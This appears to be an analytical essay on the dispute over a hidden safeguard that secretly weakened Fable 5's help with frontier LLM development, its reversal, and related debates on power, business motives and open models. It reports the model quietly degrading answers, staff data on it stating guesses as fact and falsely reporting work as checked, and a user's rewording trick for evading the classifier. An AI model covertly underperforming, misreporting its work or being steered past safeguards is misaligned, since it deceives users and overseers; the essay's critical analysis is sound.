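The argument only works if Fable 5 noticeably speeds up AI research, and Anthropic had judged that the underlying model was "well below" its human engineers and had not doubled the company's pace of progress. In a sample of 886 everyday uses by staff, the model stated an unverified guess as fact in 41 and wrongly reported work as finished or checked in 16. Before release, METR gave it 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved, but METR thought it probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. METR also said its tests were too easy to show the upper limit of the model's abilities.

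Anthropic's threshold for automated research is very high, so these findings weaken the case for a safeguard less than they might seem to. A model crosses the threshold by replacing the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or by dramatically accelerating AI progress. Anthropic said AI was already speeding up the company's work meaningfully, mostly in engineering and less in research judgement.

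Suppose engineering takes up half of a research project's time and the model makes that engineering three times as fast. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.5/3, or about 0.67, of its original time, so the team works 1.5 times as fast. Even if the model did the engineering instantly, the team would only double its speed. A speedup of 1.5 would be well short of Anthropic's threshold, but it would let a rival finish a year's work in eight months.

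Anthropic also published a comparison of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, the fallback model, on speeding up the training of a small language model. Over about 30 attempts each, Mythos 5 made the training about 70 times faster on average and Opus 4.8 about 33 times. Opus 4.8 usually stopped after one round of further improvements, treating the result as good enough, so a persistent user might get more out of it. The gap is large for this narrow task, but it doesn't show how much a whole laboratory would lose by using the weaker model.

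By August, Anthropic still believed that its progress had not doubled, but it was "less confident in this assessment", according to SiliconANGLE. So the argument has probably become stronger since June. The argument was weakest at the launch, when Anthropic chose the most controversial form of the safeguard.

### Howard's objection

Jeremy Howard, who heads the non-profit research group Fast AI, argued in a thread that Willison (2026) quoted on 10 June that a lab which has the best model and wants AI to slow down should stop its own staff from using it for frontier research. He said Anthropic had done the opposite by keeping the model for its own research and limiting everyone else, which would advance the frontier and increase the imbalance of power.

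Howard added that he didn't want to slow AI's self-improvement, and would rather "open it up and democratize it". He objected that Anthropic's actions didn't match its stated beliefs. In a report quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, the company had written that slowing the technology down "would likely be a good thing" "if it were possible to effectively slow the development". Anthropic could say that development wouldn't effectively slow if it stopped alone.

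Anthropic had made that argument in February, when it dropped a commitment to halt development if its models got ahead of its safety procedures. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that if one developer paused and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

An example with made-up numbers helps separate the two sides' claims. Suppose the leading developer makes 1.0 unit of progress a month and a follower makes 0.8, and that using the best model in research multiplies either developer's speed by 1.5.

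| Who uses the model for research | Leader's monthly progress | Follower's monthly progress | Monthly change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.5 | 1.2 | +0.3 |
| Only the leader | 1.5 | 0.8 | +0.7 |
| Only the follower | 1.0 | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| Neither | 1.0 | 0.8 | +0.2 |

Anthropic and Howard are both right, but about different effects of Anthropic's policy. The policy moves the world from the first row to the second, which slows the follower by a third, as Anthropic wants. The leader goes just as fast as before, and the gap grows more than twice as quickly, as Howard says.

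The third row shows Howard's proposal. The frontier can still advance under it, because the leader still has its staff and its older models. Howard's claim that the frontier "by definition" doesn't advance is therefore too strong. In the toy case, the frontier advances at 1.0 a month until the follower catches up, and then at 1.2.

Suppose that both developers start at the same point and that models become dangerous at 12 units. If both use the model, the leader reaches that level in 8 months and the follower in 10. If only the leader uses it, the leader still takes 8 months but the follower takes 15. The restriction therefore delays the second dangerous model by five months but does not delay the first. Under Howard's proposal, the follower builds the first dangerous model, after 10 months instead of 8. If neither developer uses the model, the first dangerous one arrives after 12 months,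 the latest of the four cases.

The toy case's most important omission is how careful each developer is. If the leader is much more careful, delaying a careless follower by five months could be valuable, especially if governments or the follower use the time to improve safeguards. Howard's proposal would then be dangerous, because it would put the careless developer in the lead. If the follower is more careful, Anthropic's policy delays the safer company. Anthropic says only that other developers might not have "commensurate safeguards", and its classifiers receive no information about whether a particular user has them.

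The toy case also treats access as all or nothing, though a developer whose requests Anthropic flags can still use Opus 4.8 or another company's model. If those alternatives multiply its speed by 1.3, it progresses at 1.04 units a month and reaches 12 units after about 11.5 months. The restriction then gains about six weeks rather than five months. The follower in the toy case also learns nothing from the leader, but Anthropic's own list of risks consists largely of ways in which real followers do. A faster leader would therefore speed up the follower even if the follower never used Claude.

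A larger lead might allow the leader to slow down when its models become dangerous, without a less careful company overtaking it. This is probably the best safety argument for widening the gap, but it depends on the leader slowing down. In August, Anthropic disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that appeared stronger than Mythos. It had no plan to release Model 2 but was not slowing development broadly, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). If Anthropic's researchers use Model 2 in their work, the company is in the second row again, this time without a classifier, because no outsider can use the model.

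### Concentration of power

Howard's worry about the gap would apply even if Anthropic were careful and its models did exactly what it intended, because a company far ahead of everyone else could have great power over businesses and governments. Anthropic recognised this danger in the Risk Report, where it wrote that automated research under human control "could disrupt the balance of power both within and between nations". A restriction that slows every developer except Anthropic may therefore reduce one of the risks in that report and increase another.

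Lambert argued in Interconnects that people who study and spread AI outside the few frontier labs are crucial to keeping it safe. He didn't believe that one private company could control such a powerful technology for long. Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense had convinced him that governments would eventually want either to control AI themselves or to have it open, and he thought an open ecosystem would be much safer. Brown's complaint was about his own work, but it fits Lambert's argument because Prime Intellect exists to help more organisations train models. Goldman reported that Behnam Neyshabur, the former Anthropic researcher, wrote that concentrating these capabilities slows scientific progress and is "net negative for humanity".

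Open models can check a dominant company's power. Customers who can run a model themselves can leave if the company raises its prices or changes its rules, and researchers can examine an open model without permission. Neither requires the open model to be as good as the best closed one. But an open model that is a year behind is a much weaker check on a company whose latest model can find security holes that nobody else can.

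Dozens of technology companies made a broader case in an open letter on 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter begins with the history of open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. The companies also warned that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". In June, for example, one government order suspended Fable 5 for everybody for almost three weeks, which could not have happened to people running an open-weight model on their own machines.

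The same example also supports the other side, since the government could act on its security concern only because Anthropic could withdraw the model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that developers who release a model's parameters can no longer revoke access, update its safeguards or prevent misuse. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that supporters regard this lack of control as the main advantage of open models. A hospital that depends on a model would not want anyone to be able to withdraw it, but almost everyone would want someone to be able to if terrorists were using it.

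Another reply to Lambert is that competition lowers safety standards, because every company fears losing ground to the least careful one. In February, Anthropic weakened its own commitment and gave competition as a reason, which is evidence for this. But it referred to AI developers in general and didn't single out open ones. The strongest competitive pressure on Anthropic presumably comes from OpenAI and Google, which have frontier models of their own, so hindering a small open-model company would do little to relieve it.

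### Safety or business?

Many critics thought safety was a cover for protecting Anthropic's business. Lambert called the hidden limit a "market entrenchment" tactic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on science and technology policy, wrote that the episode strengthened the argument that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". According to Goldman, Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public just over a week before the release.

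Anthropic has an obvious commercial reason to restrict its rivals. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, by the technology analyst Ben Thompson in Stratechery, explains that frontier labs have lost tens of billions of dollars building models that open-model developers, mainly in China, then distil and turn into cheap commodities. If free models become good enough for most work, the labs may never recover their costs. A company in that position would not want to help its competitors even if their models were safe.

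Some of Anthropic's behaviour fits this motive better than safety. A company that cared only about safety would help careful developers and restrict careless ones, but neither the competing-use clause nor the safeguard depends on a developer's precautions. Anthropic has not described any way for a rival to earn access by showing that it protects its models as well as Anthropic protects Claude. Anthropic also introduced the competing-use clause long before Fable 5, when Claude could do far less to speed up AI research.

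Other decisions fit a safety motive better. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April and doesn't plan to release Model 2, and both decisions presumably cost it revenue. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) proposes that governments require developers to test their models for four kinds of risk, publish the results and issue a risk report at least every six months. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, calls Anthropic's strategy "regulatory capture", meaning that it uses fear of AI to win rules that only it can easily follow. But Amodei has welcomed proposals that would entirely exempt less capable models, including those of start-ups and academics. This weakens the charge as it applies to small developers, although a start-up that reached the frontier would still have to pay to comply.

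Howard's proposal would be a more revealing test, because a company that stopped using its best model for frontier research would be giving up something valuable. Anthropic has not done this, but that doesn't prove a commercial motive. In the Risk Report, it said that staying at the frontier lets it make safety practices cheap enough for other developers to copy and speak about AI with more authority, but that it wouldn't keep its position "at all costs". If the company believes this, it sees revenue and a lead over rivals partly as ways to make AI safer, so commercial and safety motives would lead it to most of the same decisions.

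Thompson holds a similar view. He thinks Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe their safety arguments, and finds it a "most beautiful coincidence" that their policies keep turning out to be good for business. Their sincerity worries him because people who are sure of their good intentions can justify almost anything. He inferred from the first version of the safeguard that Anthropic doesn't think anyone else should be making frontier models. This overstates the policy, which withheld Claude's full help but didn't try to stop anyone from using other tools. It would, however, fairly describe the policy's effect if every other frontier lab adopted the same rule and no good open model existed.

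Zvi Mowshowitz was more sympathetic. He thought Anthropic had fully legitimate reasons to stop others from using Fable 5 to develop frontier models, whether it was worried about their safety, competition or both. Thompson didn't begrudge Anthropic this either. But Mowshowitz criticised the company for presenting the restriction purely as a safety measure. Anthropic could justify the restriction commercially just by showing that it is entitled to choose whom it helps, but a safety justification needs evidence that the restriction reduces risk, and the company has published very little of it.

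### Amodei's statement on open-weight models

In July, the argument moved from Claude to open-weight models in general, when reports suggested that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese ones. The open letter of 24 July, led by Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, urged the government not to restrict open-weight models. OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend, leaving Anthropic the only frontier lab to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

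Amodei responded on 27 July in a statement on Anthropic's website. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build AI more powerful than America's and use it for permanent military superiority or for repression, which it could do whether or not it published the parameters. He also worried that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. He wrote that open-weight models may be riskier here, but that banning American businesses from using them wouldn't help, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Such a ban would protect US AI companies from competition, which he said "has never been my goal".

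He also wanted the United States to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and crack down on industrial-scale distillation, and he supported mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He agreed with much of the letter, including its claims that open weights strengthen competition and give customers more control. But he doubted that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. He feared that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a vaccine would take years to make and distribute.

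Mike Masnick, who writes about technology policy, replied in Techdirt (2026) that Amodei opposed a ban on open models while asking for conditions that would make good ones impossible. His best argument was that if governments test every capable model before release, they will find dangerous abilities however the developer produced them. A crackdown on distillation then "adds nothing on safety" and only hurts cheaper competitors. He also expected mandatory testing to become paperwork that only the largest companies could afford.

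Masnick's point about distillation is persuasive for models that a developer intends to release, but it doesn't address Amodei's main fear. A government that secretly trains a model for its army won't submit it for testing. If distillation lets that government get closer to the frontier with fewer chips, making distillation harder could reduce the danger. But it would also protect Anthropic's business, so Masnick is right to be suspicious of it.

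It is also unclear how well restrictions on access to Claude work. Trump administration officials said in July that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model almost as good as the frontier models, must have been distilled from Fable 5. Masnick reported that several people he had spoken to couldn't see how, since Fable 5 had been available for so little time. Either Anthropic's safeguards against distillation failed at least once, as the officials' claim implies, or a competitor got close to the frontier without Fable 5. The competitor might have got there sooner with Fable 5's help, so neither possibility shows that the restrictions had no effect.

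Amodei's three measures would not change Anthropic's terms, which fit poorly with his praise for harmless open models. The competing-use clause still bars a non-profit from using Claude to build a small open-weight chatbot, even though Amodei would call that chatbot a public good.

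## Why did the complaint spread so fast?

The original complaint, about one passage in the system card, got a quick result. Less than 27 hours after Simon Willison quoted the passage on his blog, WIRED reported that Anthropic would make the safeguard visible. The arguments about safety, business and open models continued into the summer.

### Timeline

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Just before midnight UTC, Willison (2026) wrote in *claude-mythos-fable* that he had been testing the model for about five and a half hours, so it was available by about 2:30 pm on the US East Coast. Understanding AI noted that the passage about frontier development was on page 13 of the card. Jonathon Ready wrote about the passage on his blog, and Willison found Ready's post through Hacker News that evening. Nathan Lambert's essay in Interconnects also came out on release day.

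| UTC | US Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June, by about 18:30 | 9 June, 2:30 pm | Fable 5 is available |
| 10 June, 00:37 | 9 June, 8:37 pm | Willison links to Ready's post and quotes the system card |
| 10 June, 06:29 | 10 June, 2:29 am | Jeremy Howard posts his argument on X |
| 10 June, 17:43 | 10 June, 1:43 pm | Fortune publishes Goldman's story, which she later updates with the change of policy |
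| 11 June, 03:18 | 10 June, 11:18 pm | Maxwell Zeff of WIRED posts the news of the change |
| 11 June, 03:45 | 10 June, 11:45 pm | Willison links to WIRED's report |
| 11 June, 05:56 | 11 June, 1:56 am | Anthropic's ClaudeDevs account explains the change on X |

The times for the posts on X come from their ID numbers, and the other times come from the publishers' timestamps. Accounts differ about the date of the reversal because it was still the evening of 10 June in San Francisco, where Anthropic has its headquarters, when ClaudeDevs posted.

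The critics found the safeguard described in the documentation, and its hidden version didn't switch models. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* wrongly reported that researchers had noticed Fable 5 quietly rerouting their requests to a lesser model, and that the documentation didn't disclose this.

The complaint spread quickly partly because nobody had to prove it. A careful test of whether Fable 5 gave worse advice about training code could have taken weeks, but anyone could post a screenshot of Anthropic's own statement that the safeguards "will not be visible to the user", and people did. One of the busiest Reddit threads on the subject was a screenshot of a discussion on X that quoted the model's card.

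The word "sabotage" spread along with the passage. It was already in the web address of Ready's post. Howard then wrote that Anthropic had "said they'll sabotage others who try", although Anthropic had not used the word. Dean Ball called the policy "secret sabotage", and by the next night the word was in WIRED's headline.

### Who objected, and to what

Lambert was among the angriest of the open-model researchers. On X he wrote that having his access to the best models "rug pulled in an under the table fashion" was appalling, and that it made Anthropic look "anti-science, and therefore anti-progress and anti-safety", as Goldman reported. He was more measured in Interconnects, where he accepted that Anthropic was within its rights to use the visible filters for cybersecurity and biology, though he found them frustrating. But he couldn't accept being unable to trust the best available model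 in his own field. Will Brown objected instead to being barred from using the model for his work, which a visible safeguard would still have hindered.

AINews (2026), a largely automated digest of online AI discussion, also listed Clément Delangue among the critics. He runs Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. The digest also named the venture capitalist Martin Casado and Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database and posts as antirez. According to AINews, the critics' common worries were that outsiders could no longer tell what the model could really do, that results would be hard to reproduce, and that people would stop trusting its answers in neighbouring fields.

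Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist behind the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures, expressed a view shared by many academics. AINews paraphrased her as arguing that scientific progress requires access to the best tools, including AI. Her objection is to the restriction itself, because scientists who are openly refused the best tool still don't have it. Howard, whose research group is a non-profit, also objected to the restriction, arguing that it would increase the leading lab's power.

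Safety researchers had a particular reason to be upset, because a safeguard that Anthropic had justified on safety grounds might hinder their own work. Goldman noted that the critics included safety experts who usually agree with the company. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has worked on alignment at OpenAI, was among those who objected publicly. Nick Cammarata, an interpretability researcher, was reluctant to use the model at all.

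Mowshowitz quoted a post by someone called Nick, possibly Cammarata, who said Fable 5 worked for his interpretability research as long as he said "for safety reasons every six words" and never used the word "improve". To avoid sounding as if he wanted an improvement, he described his goal as less "polysemanticity" (one part of a network responding to several unrelated things) rather than more "monosemanticity", although the two goals are the same. Mowshowitz presumed that people posting such advice were mostly joking or guessing.

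Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, was less surprised than most. He wrote that he had argued for eight months that things were heading in this direction. He objected to concentrating the capabilities in one place, so a notice on the screen would have done little to satisfy him.

Ball, the former White House adviser, emphasized the secrecy. According to Engadget, he wrote that degrading the model's performance on machine-learning research "*without telling the user*" was "shockingly hostile and a terrible look". AINews attributed a narrower criticism to Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board; Dzmitry Bahdanau, who helped invent the attention mechanism used in language models; and Rohan Anil, a machine-learning researcher. All three reportedly thought that, even if Anthropic wanted to restrict frontier work, an open refusal or downgrade would be easier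 to defend.

Ordinary users also had a complaint about money. Fable 5 cost twice as much per token as Opus 4.8, and Engadget reported that researchers were concerned about paying for a model that didn't do what they expected. If the safeguard weakened an answer, the customer presumably still paid the higher price.

Two users in a Reddit thread summarised by AINews believed they had seen the effects of the safeguard. One said that Fable 5 had cut a locally run model's context window (the amount of text it can process at once) to 256 tokens and turned off that model's reasoning. The other said Fable 5 had invented numbers in a report on a model's activations. Neither showed that the safeguard was responsible, but such accounts added new examples to the complaint.

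### Who was content, or defended Anthropic

Some well-known users barely mentioned the safeguard. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and innovation at the Wharton business school, wrote that Fable 5 outperformed almost every other public model he had used "by a considerable margin". Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called it a "super exciting release" and thought the safeguards were a little too sensitive at launch. Karpathy had joined Anthropic the month before, so his enthusiasm is weaker evidence than Mollick's. In the remarks Goldman quoted, neither man defended the secrecy.

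Mowshowitz came closest to defending the company. He condemned the secrecy but thought some critics had dramatically overreacted. He asked whether anyone would demand the same complete loyalty from a human executive assistant that they were demanding from an AI tool. The comparison helps justify the restriction, since an assistant can refuse some work. But few employers would tolerate an assistant who did a task badly on purpose and handed it in as normal work, so the comparison doesn't justify the secrecy.

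He also reported that Timothy Lee, who runs Understanding AI, and another commentator, Tom Lee, were initially confused by the strength of the reaction. So even some people who follow AI closely didn't find the passage outrageous on first reading, though that doesn't mean they supported the policy.

The Batch made a similar distinction in *Behold Mythos!*, its report on the release. It considered it reasonable to offer the full model to a few partners and a restricted version to everyone else while security teams prepared, but had reservations about weakening the model's help for potential competitors.

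### How much did Kirsch's reply matter?

Andreas Kirsch's reply seems to have reached very few people. A capture of the exchange shows that it had 198 views, while Brown's post had about 1,500 likes and 52,100 views, about 260 times as many.

These counts keep rising after someone records them, and the capture doesn't show how quickly either post gained its audience. X also counts a view when a post appears on a screen, whether or not anyone reads it. A post with 198 views could still matter if a journalist or an Anthropic executive saw it, but there is no sign that one did. Goldman and Engadget quoted neither Kirsch nor Brown, and AINews didn't include either man among the critics it chose as representative.

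Kirsch's point wasn't news either, because it was in the disputed passage, which Willison and Lambert had both quoted on 9 June, Eastern time. Digg's headline made Kirsch seem more prominent in the dispute than he was at the time.

Brown's post clearly reached more people, but it was one complaint among many. The quotations in Fortune's story came from Lambert, Howard, Ball and Neyshabur, and the criticism would very probably have spread without Brown.

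### Why it spread

The complaint probably spread fast mainly because of who the safeguard affected. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic, but the people who send that traffic include many who write about AI models for a living or have large followings on X. They could understand a phrase like "steering vectors" without an explanation, and many were trying the model that day. A restriction on the same share of requests from accountants might have taken weeks to become a public dispute.

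Reactions elsewhere support this. AINews, which follows 544 accounts on X, wrote that the hidden limit "dominated the discourse" there. AINews also scores Reddit threads by activity. In its section on forums for people who run models on their own computers, a thread about the limit scored 1,967. In its section on less technical forums, the most active thread about Fable 5 scored 6,875. Its author was worried about AI inequality, because selected partners got Mythos 5 while the public got a restricted version that would soon be more expensive. A thread praising the model's programming scored 1,836. AINews doesn't explain how it calculates these scores, but they suggest that the hidden limit was the main subject for specialists and only one of several for everyone else.

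The policy mattered more because the model was so good. Lambert called Fable 5 "definitely the smartest model available to the general public", and AINews found that even many critics of the policy thought the model was excellent. Researchers who can't trust a mediocre model can use another one, but losing Fable 5's full help meant falling behind people who still had it, including Anthropic's own staff.

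Secrecy best explains how broad the criticism became, because people who disagreed about the restriction itself could all object to weakening an answer without notice. Toner and Bahdanau could have accepted an open restriction, while Howard, Li, Neyshabur and Willison objected to the restriction or its effects whether or not users could see it. Willison found Anthropic's talk of AI accelerating its own development "pretty science-fiction". After the reversal, Willison (2026) welcomed the new visibility but wanted the company to drop the whole category.

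If secrecy had united the critics, they should have divided once it ended, and to some extent they did. Mowshowitz considered the matter mostly solved. According to him, Ball thought Anthropic should have known better but had quickly done the right thing, and that its remaining safeguards were crude but basically necessary. Lambert credited the company with changing course quickly but wrote that this didn't fully repair the broken trust. This evidence is imperfect, however, because anger often fades after an apology, and two days later the government's order took Fable 5 away from everybody and gave the same people something else to argue about.

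The omission from the launch post explains the tone of the complaint better than its speed. In the post, Anthropic had promised to tell users about every fallback, so anyone who then reached page 13 of the card could feel misled. Goldman described the paragraph as "buried", and both Willison and Understanding AI wrote that it was "tucked away", although a company trying to conceal a policy would be unlikely to publish it. Readers found the passage within about six hours. If Anthropic had put it in the launch post, people would have found it immediately and the complaint might have spread even faster, but it would have been harder to accuse the company of hiding it.

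Anthropic's staff were also slow to answer. None seems to have publicly defended the policy in the first 24 hours. An early reply might have helped the many researchers who were worried that ordinary fine-tuning or interpretability work would trigger the safeguard. It could also have made things worse, since any defence of secret weakening would have given critics something else to quote. Mowshowitz gave Anthropic's reversal an "A+", partly because the company hadn't first tried to defend its mistake in public. He gave its explanation a B− because he wanted the company to take more responsibility for the error and how it happened.

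Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, published an essay on AI policy, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, while the backlash was under way. He argued that AI was advancing faster than institutions could respond and called for stronger oversight of frontier models. AINews ranked his post about the essay first for engagement among that day's technical and policy posts. Critics noticed that Anthropic was asking for stronger public controls just after introducing a private one that its users couldn't see. The essay probably brought more attention to the dispute.

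Anthropic had also upset some business customers with a separate rule that let it keep their Fable 5 prompts and the model's answers for 30 days, even if they had previously arranged for it to keep nothing. AINews noted that this immediately ruled out the model for organisations that can't allow any retention. These customers may not have cared about pretraining pipelines, but they were complaining about the same release on the same day, and some of them also concluded that a business shouldn't depend on one company's model.

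It is harder to tell how much the earlier complaints about quiet changes to Claude Code contributed. They may have mattered to developers who used the tool every day, because a second secret loss of quality looks like a pattern. But none of the critics Goldman quoted mentioned Claude Code, and the reasons they gave were enough to explain their anger.

An older political dispute may have mattered more. Mowshowitz wrote that Ball saw the reaction as "reinvigorating the anti-SB-1047 coalition". SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. Its opponents included Li, Howard, and many open-model developers who feared that safety rules would entrench the biggest companies. When Anthropic restricted competitors in the name of safety, these people already knew one another and had their argument ready. That helps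 explain their quick response, though it doesn't account for critics who normally support safety measures.

### Why Anthropic changed course

Outside observers mostly attributed Anthropic's reversal to the backlash. Understanding AI wrote that the backlash was so intense that Anthropic "quickly capitulated", and Willison wrote that the company had backed down in the face of widespread outrage. In the ClaudeDevs statement, Anthropic instead said that it had made the wrong trade-off between speed and visibility, and that users "should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place, and why". It apologised but didn't mention the criticism.

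Users had just as good a claim to visibility on 9 June, when Anthropic decided against it. The company was already using visible fallbacks elsewhere, so it hadn't overlooked the alternative. The main thing known to have changed by the following night was the public reaction, so the backlash very likely caused the reversal, or at least determined its timing. Anthropic's stated reason may still be sincere, because people often recognise a mistake only when others object. Mowshowitz presumed that the company, like the two Lees, hadn't expected such a strong response.

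It is not known which part of the reaction mattered most. Researchers' posts were the most visible part, but large customers may have complained in private. According to AINews, Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported that usage was moving from Anthropic towards OpenAI. Anthropic had just filed to go public and would have taken that seriously if it saw the same shift in its own figures. Employees may also have objected before or after the release, but no account of their discussions has become public.

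The final events are just as ambiguous. WIRED had Anthropic's statement more than two and a half hours before ClaudeDevs posted its explanation. Zeff's questions may have pushed the company to decide that evening, or it may already have decided and given him the news first. It is also not known when engineers began work on the visible version. If they had started before the release, the backlash only brought forward a change Anthropic was going to make anyway.

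## What did the reversal change, and what stayed in force?

After the 11 June change, Fable 5 was no longer supposed to give secretly weakened answers to requests that Anthropic classed as frontier LLM development. Instead, an older model would answer them or the system would block them, and the user could find out which had happened. Anthropic still restricted the same category of work, and its announcement did not withdraw the competing-use clause.

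### One request under both systems

Suppose a university group is building a small open-weight chatbot. One of its engineers asks Fable 5 for a pretraining pipeline that removes duplicates from two trillion tokens of web text and keeps 256 chips supplied with data. Anthropic gave pretraining pipelines as its first example of what the safeguard targets, so assume the classifier flags the request.

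On 9 June, the hidden safeguard would have weakened Fable 5's help, and the answer would still have appeared under Fable 5's name. The engineer might have received a working pipeline that left the chips idle a fifth of the time, and would probably have blamed this on the difficulty of the problem.

Under the new policy, what happens to a request depends on how the engineer reaches the model. Anthropic explained in the revised system card that in the web, desktop and mobile apps, the request goes to the most recent Opus model, which was Opus 4.8 in June, and a notice names the model that answered. Some other Claude interfaces do the same and don't let the user change the setting. On the API, the system blocks the request and returns a reason, unless the developer has set up a fallback.

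When the apps switch a conversation to Opus, it stays there until the user changes the model back, according to Anthropic's support article *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Changing back may not help, because the original request is still part of the conversation and can trigger the classifier again. The classifier also checks everything else the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so an engineer who only wants a chart relabelled might be switched to Opus because the model opened a training script. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case the conversation pauses and they can reword the message.

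Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, explains that a blocked API request returns the normal code for a completed request, with "refusal" as the reason for stopping and "frontier_llm" as the category. A program that checks only for errors will miss the refusal. If the group sends a thousand requests overnight without checking for refusals, it may find unexplained gaps in the results the next morning.

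The group can avoid the gaps by naming up to three fallback models or letting Anthropic choose one. The response then includes the name of the model that answered. For about an hour after a fallback, the API may send later turns of the same conversation to the fallback model without trying Fable 5 again. Those turns lack the marker that records a handover, but they still include the model's name. A researcher who wants to know which model did the work has to record that name.

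This is still a big improvement for the engineer, who now knows to check the pipeline carefully or ask another company's model.

### What visibility cost

Anthropic acknowledged more false positives as a drawback. Users can report them, and API customers can appeal. Anthropic says in the support article that these reports help it narrow the safeguards, but it gives no timetable for reviewing individual requests. A researcher with a close deadline would do better to reword the question or use another model.

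By September, users also had to pay for some refusals. If the frontier-development classifier stops a request before the model has written anything, Anthropic charges for the request at the normal rate. At Fable 5.1's price of $10 per million input tokens, a blocked request containing 200,000 tokens of code costs $2, and Anthropic then charges separately for the fallback model's answer. Anthropic says it does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It also charges for blocked biology and distillation requests, but not for cybersecurity ones, and says the categories it charges for have its lowest false-positive rates.

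That is the best available evidence of how precise the classifier has become, but it isn't very informative. Anthropic has published no rate for AI development, so the classifier may look good only in comparison with the cybersecurity one. In the developer guide, Anthropic instead claims "low volumes of false positives", which could be true even if most of the flags were wrong. It also acknowledges there that "benign machine learning work" can trigger the category.

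Switching models in the middle of a conversation also slightly reduces safety. In the system card for Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, Anthropic reported an audit of about 720 simulated scenarios with the classifiers and fallbacks turned on. Misbehaviour rose slightly on several measures because the older models that took over were less aligned than Fable 5.1. Anthropic called these regressions minor and noted that the older models are also less able to help someone do harm. The audit covered all the classifiers together, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from requests about AI development.

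### The terms of service did not change

WIRED broke the news under the headline *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, and Willison (2026) passed the story on under the same headline. The word "policy" could easily lead someone who read only the headline to think that Anthropic had changed its terms of service and that researchers could now use Claude to build competing models.

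Anthropic's statement covered "Fable 5's safeguards for frontier LLM development" and promised only "to make them visible". Fortune (2026) reported that the company would continue to downgrade some requests, partly because its terms prohibit using the model to create competitors. The revised system card kept the sentence about the terms that Kirsch had apparently relied on, and the clause in the terms had the same wording in November. We found no announcement withdrawing the clause.

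The visible version made the connection with the contract more explicit. In the June edition of its developer guide *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic applied the "frontier_llm" category to requests that might help someone build a rival model, and cited its commercial terms as the source of the restriction. The guide gives only this commercial rule as the reason for the refusal and leaves out the safety argument from the system card. A separate billing guide lists categories for cybersecurity, biology and attempts to extract the model's reasoning, but none for frontier development. Anthropic probably wrote that guide for the first version of the safeguard, which didn't refuse anything.

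The competing-use clause restricts what customers may use any Claude model for, so the university group breaches it by getting its chatbot's pipeline from Opus 4.8 just as it would by getting it from Fable 5. Yet Anthropic's own safeguard passes the request to Opus 4.8, which is less capable but will usually answer. The group might argue that Anthropic thereby approved the work, but the commercial terms require express approval, and an automatic fallback doesn't seem to qualify.

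Will Brown therefore gained little from the change. He could now see, from a notice naming the fallback model, when Fable 5 had stopped helping him, but the terms still barred the work. The notice also didn't address his complaint, quoted in The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*, that Anthropic had seemed to be telling the public, "We don't trust anybody else to do AI research."

Anthropic also kept its separate rule of storing Fable 5 prompts and answers for 30 days. The Decoder reported that the period could extend to two years if Anthropic flagged a policy violation, and that Microsoft restricted its staff's use of the model because of the rule. Anthropic later relaxed the rule for some customers. According to the product page for the November model, *Claude Fable 5.2*, eligible customers can use that model without retention while Anthropic prepares a system that monitors data stored on the customer's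 own infrastructure.

### What Willison and Lambert still wanted

Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but thought it would be "a whole lot better" if Anthropic dropped this category of refusals entirely. That would have meant returning to the situation before Fable 5, when the contract forbade building competing models but Anthropic didn't use a classifier to prevent it. Anthropic would presumably argue again that the terms need enforcing.

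Lambert was willing to accept the visible version. As an AI researcher, he was sad to lose access to the latest models for some of his work, though he had expected Anthropic to restrict it eventually. He still called for a programme to give academics and non-profit researchers, himself included, access without the safeguards. He thought that science advances when many independent people test one another's ideas, and that this can't happen if only a few companies have the best tools.

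Lambert's proposal would be easy to apply to someone who studies the activations of published models, because that work competes with nobody, but harder to apply to a non-profit that builds fully open models. Such a group publishes its data, code and parameters, so any improvement Fable 5 made to its pipeline would reach everyone who downloaded them, including the developers Anthropic wants to slow down. Anthropic could admit people by project instead of by type of employer, which would help many safety researchers but leave out some of the open-model work that Lambert values most.

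### Nineteen days offline

The export controls make the change's effect almost impossible to measure. Anthropic suspended the model the day after revising the card, so researchers had hardly any time to use the visible version.

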